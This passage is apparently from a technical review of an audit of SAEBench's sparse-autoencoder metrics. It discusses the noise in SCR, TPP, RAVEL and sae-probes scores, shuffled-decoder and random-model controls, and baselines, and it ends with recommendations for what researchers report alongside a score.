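Chanin also varied the artificial model, for example by making features more frequent, and reports that SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 down to −0.10. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, and with five items a rank correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5 even when the rankings are unrelated, so the low values may partly reflect chance.

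This part of the audit has no result for RAVEL, because RAVEL needs a real language model that answers questions about cities. Its low noise therefore does not show whether it ranks SAEs correctly.

### Telling early training from late

For the third check, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points in training. He argues that a good score should rise as an SAE learns, as RAVEL's Disentangle score did. TPP rose for all four SAEs when computed with up to 10 latents, but fell for all four when computed with 50 or more. SCR computed with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

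This decline could be consistent with the original evidence that both scores rise with training, because the two experiments cover different periods. Karvonen and colleagues trained for 200 million tokens and saw most of the rise in SCR within the first 20 million. Chanin calculated his slopes only from the period after the first 100 million. A score that rises quickly and then slowly falls would produce both results. His remark that the decline would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one is too strong, because the slopes exclude the start of training.

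Separation also may not improve with training. Absorption can improve both terms of an SAE's loss, so longer training could produce better reconstructions but more tangled concepts, and a falling score would then be correct. The artificial data are stronger evidence against SCR with large sets, because there the quality of each SAE is known rather than inferred from the amount of training.

A second experiment tested whether the scores could distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested groups the training loss used at each step. Only seven of 34 scores differed clearly between the variants. Four of these measure reconstruction or the share of latents in use, two are forms of sparse probing, and the last is RAVEL's Disentangle score. For SCR with 20 latents, the variant accounted for 15% of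 the variation and the training seed for 68%. For TPP with 20 latents, the variant accounted for 5%, and most of the rest was fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next.

For SCR at 10 latents and TPP at 10 and 20 latents, a different one of the four variants scored best with each training seed. Chanin notes that random winners would produce this pattern more than a third of the time, so it only illustrates the problem. The four variants may also separate concepts about equally well, in which case valid scores should not differ much between them. Either way, if a researcher trains each variant once and picks the one with the best SCR score, the choice depends mostly on the training seed.

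If the tests all measured separation, they should rank SAEs similarly. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs and 0.08 across the four similar ones, though correlations over only four items are crude.

### What a broken SAE scores

Chanin recommends sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that was added to SAEBench after its publication. It uses 113 data sets instead of 5 and had very little noise. However, one of his controls shows that it does not test the decoder, which is half of an SAE. He took a public SAE with 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so that every latent fired as before but added a different latent's direction. He also built a random SAE with about the same L0.

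| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability, judged by a language model | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The sae-probes test uses only the latents' values, so it measures detection. Shuffling an SAE's decoder makes the SAE useless for editing but doesn't change its score. However reliable the test is, it can't replace a test of separation, because the latent for red round things mixes the two concepts in its decoder direction, which sae-probes doesn't use.

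The SCR and RAVEL scores do change when the decoder is shuffled. Chanin counts TPP as passing too, but its original score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so a drop of 0.042 is not clearly outside the noise. RAVEL fell to 0.29, well below the score of about 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get, because the broken SAE spoiled unrelated answers far more often than it changed the target. SAEBench's version of RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, so an SAE with the wrong directions feeds the model a meaningless activation and ruins all its answers. This control therefore shows that RAVEL detects a failed reconstruction, but it doesn't test whether RAVEL detects a subtle mixture of two concepts.

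### SAEs trained on a random language model

SAEBench contains a different control, which uses SAEs trained on an untrained language model. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, and others on the same model with its initial random weights. The random model has learned no concepts, so its SAEs should score worse than those from the trained model. They scored much worse on SCR and sparse probing, but better on TPP.

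Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading this as a fault in the test. They say comparing the two models may be misleading because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. In the sparse probing test, for instance, a probe on the full activation reached 84% accuracy on the random model and 94% on the trained one.

It is fair to reply that TPP was designed to rank SAEs on the same model. The point about accuracy is less convincing, because a probe that starts with lower accuracy has less room to fall. If half of the test texts belong to the class, a probe that starts at 94% can lose 44 points before it reaches chance, while one that starts at 84% can lose only 34. For this reason alone, the random model should get the lower TPP score. The reply could still be right if weak probes put many texts close to their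 threshold, where a small edit is enough to change the answer. Reporting each drop as a share of the largest possible drop, and listing targeted and untargeted drops separately, would help to test this.

Another possible explanation is that TPP rewards differences in vocabulary. A random network still passes on information about which words are in the text, so an SAE could learn a latent for "dental". Zeroing that latent would damage the dentist probe without affecting the filmmaker probe, which is enough to score well on TPP. But this doesn't easily explain why the random model did badly on SCR, since pronouns are words too.

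Whatever the cause of the control result, it means that a high TPP score does not establish that the SAE has found concepts the language model learned. The untrained SAE's strong performance on TPP without a language model as judge supports the same conclusion. TPP could still rank sparse, trained SAEs on a single model correctly, but given Chanin's results on artificial data, that claim needs separate evidence.

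### Baselines without an SAE

An SAE's score also needs to be compared with the scores of simpler ways of dividing up an activation. SAEBench includes principal components in all its charts, treating each component as a latent. Together the components rebuild the activation perfectly, but nearly all of them are active on every input, so they can't be compared with SAEs at equal sparsity. SAEs scored higher than the components on interpretability and on sparse probing, where the gap grew as the number of latents rose from one to five. SAEs also scored higher than single entries of the activation, which gave a probing accuracy of only 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B.

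These advantages concern detection and readability. SAEs do less well on editing tasks, as the results for neurons on RAVEL showed, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform SAEs on several of their tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025) reports that simple methods without an SAE did about as well at identifying spurious correlations. The audit also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Chanin's own random SAE did much worse than the original, so the result probably depends on how much of the baseline is random.

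A respectable RAVEL score looks weaker when compared with a supervised skyline. The SAE with 65,000 latents scored 0.706, and the skyline scored 0.87. The SAE's edits changed the target in 68% of cases and wrongly changed other answers in 26%, a margin of about 41 points. The skyline's margin is 74 points, so the SAE achieves a little over half of the selectivity known to be possible on this test.

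### Few concepts and one main model

The tests also examine very little of an SAE. TPP covers ten classes, so with 20 latents per class it tests at most 200 latents, or 0.3% of an SAE with 65,000. SCR always pairs its classes with either gender or sentiment. Karvonen and colleagues say the shortage of labelled concepts is a limitation and a source of noise. Chanin suggests using more data sets and training the probes more carefully. Adding concepts would make average scores less noisy, but it would not correct a formula that ranks a perfect SAE below flawed ones.

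Most conclusions about SAE designs also come from Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect this is because small models represent professions too weakly. That can't fully explain the result, because in the SHIFT experiments a linear classifier trained on balanced data from the even smaller Pythia-70M told professors from nurses with 93% accuracy. The explanation fits product categories better, since probes on Pythia-70M identified them poorly. Publishing the probes' accuracy before any edit would show which concepts a model represents well enough for the test to be meaningful.

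### What to report with a score

Karvonen and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the audit, and researchers continue to report these scores. A reader can judge such a result only if it comes with the following:

- Several seeds, for training the SAE as well as for running the test, with the spread of the scores. Repeating only the test misses the variation between training runs, which was the largest source of variation for SCR with 20 latents.
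- Scores for a range of set sizes. A design that wins at 20 latents and loses at 100 may only be spreading its concepts differently.
- A range of L0 values, covering at least the usual 20 to 200, with a comparison SAE trained on the same data at each one.
- The probe's settings and the version of the software. In Chanin's artificial test, raising the probe's batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation between SCR and true quality from 0.79 to 0.54. SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the guide to the code, points to a frozen version that reproduces the published results.
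- The score of an edit that does nothing, measured on the same inputs. It is 0 for SCR and TPP but varies between attributes on RAVEL. SAEs trained on a random model are a useful second control.
- A supervised skyline on the same inputs, such as DAS for RAVEL or LEACE for SCR, and the accuracy of every probe before the edit.
- The full matrix of effects, with a row for each concept edited and a column for each concept measured. For the three city attributes in SAEBench's RAVEL, that is nine numbers instead of one, and they would show directly whether editing the country also changes the language.
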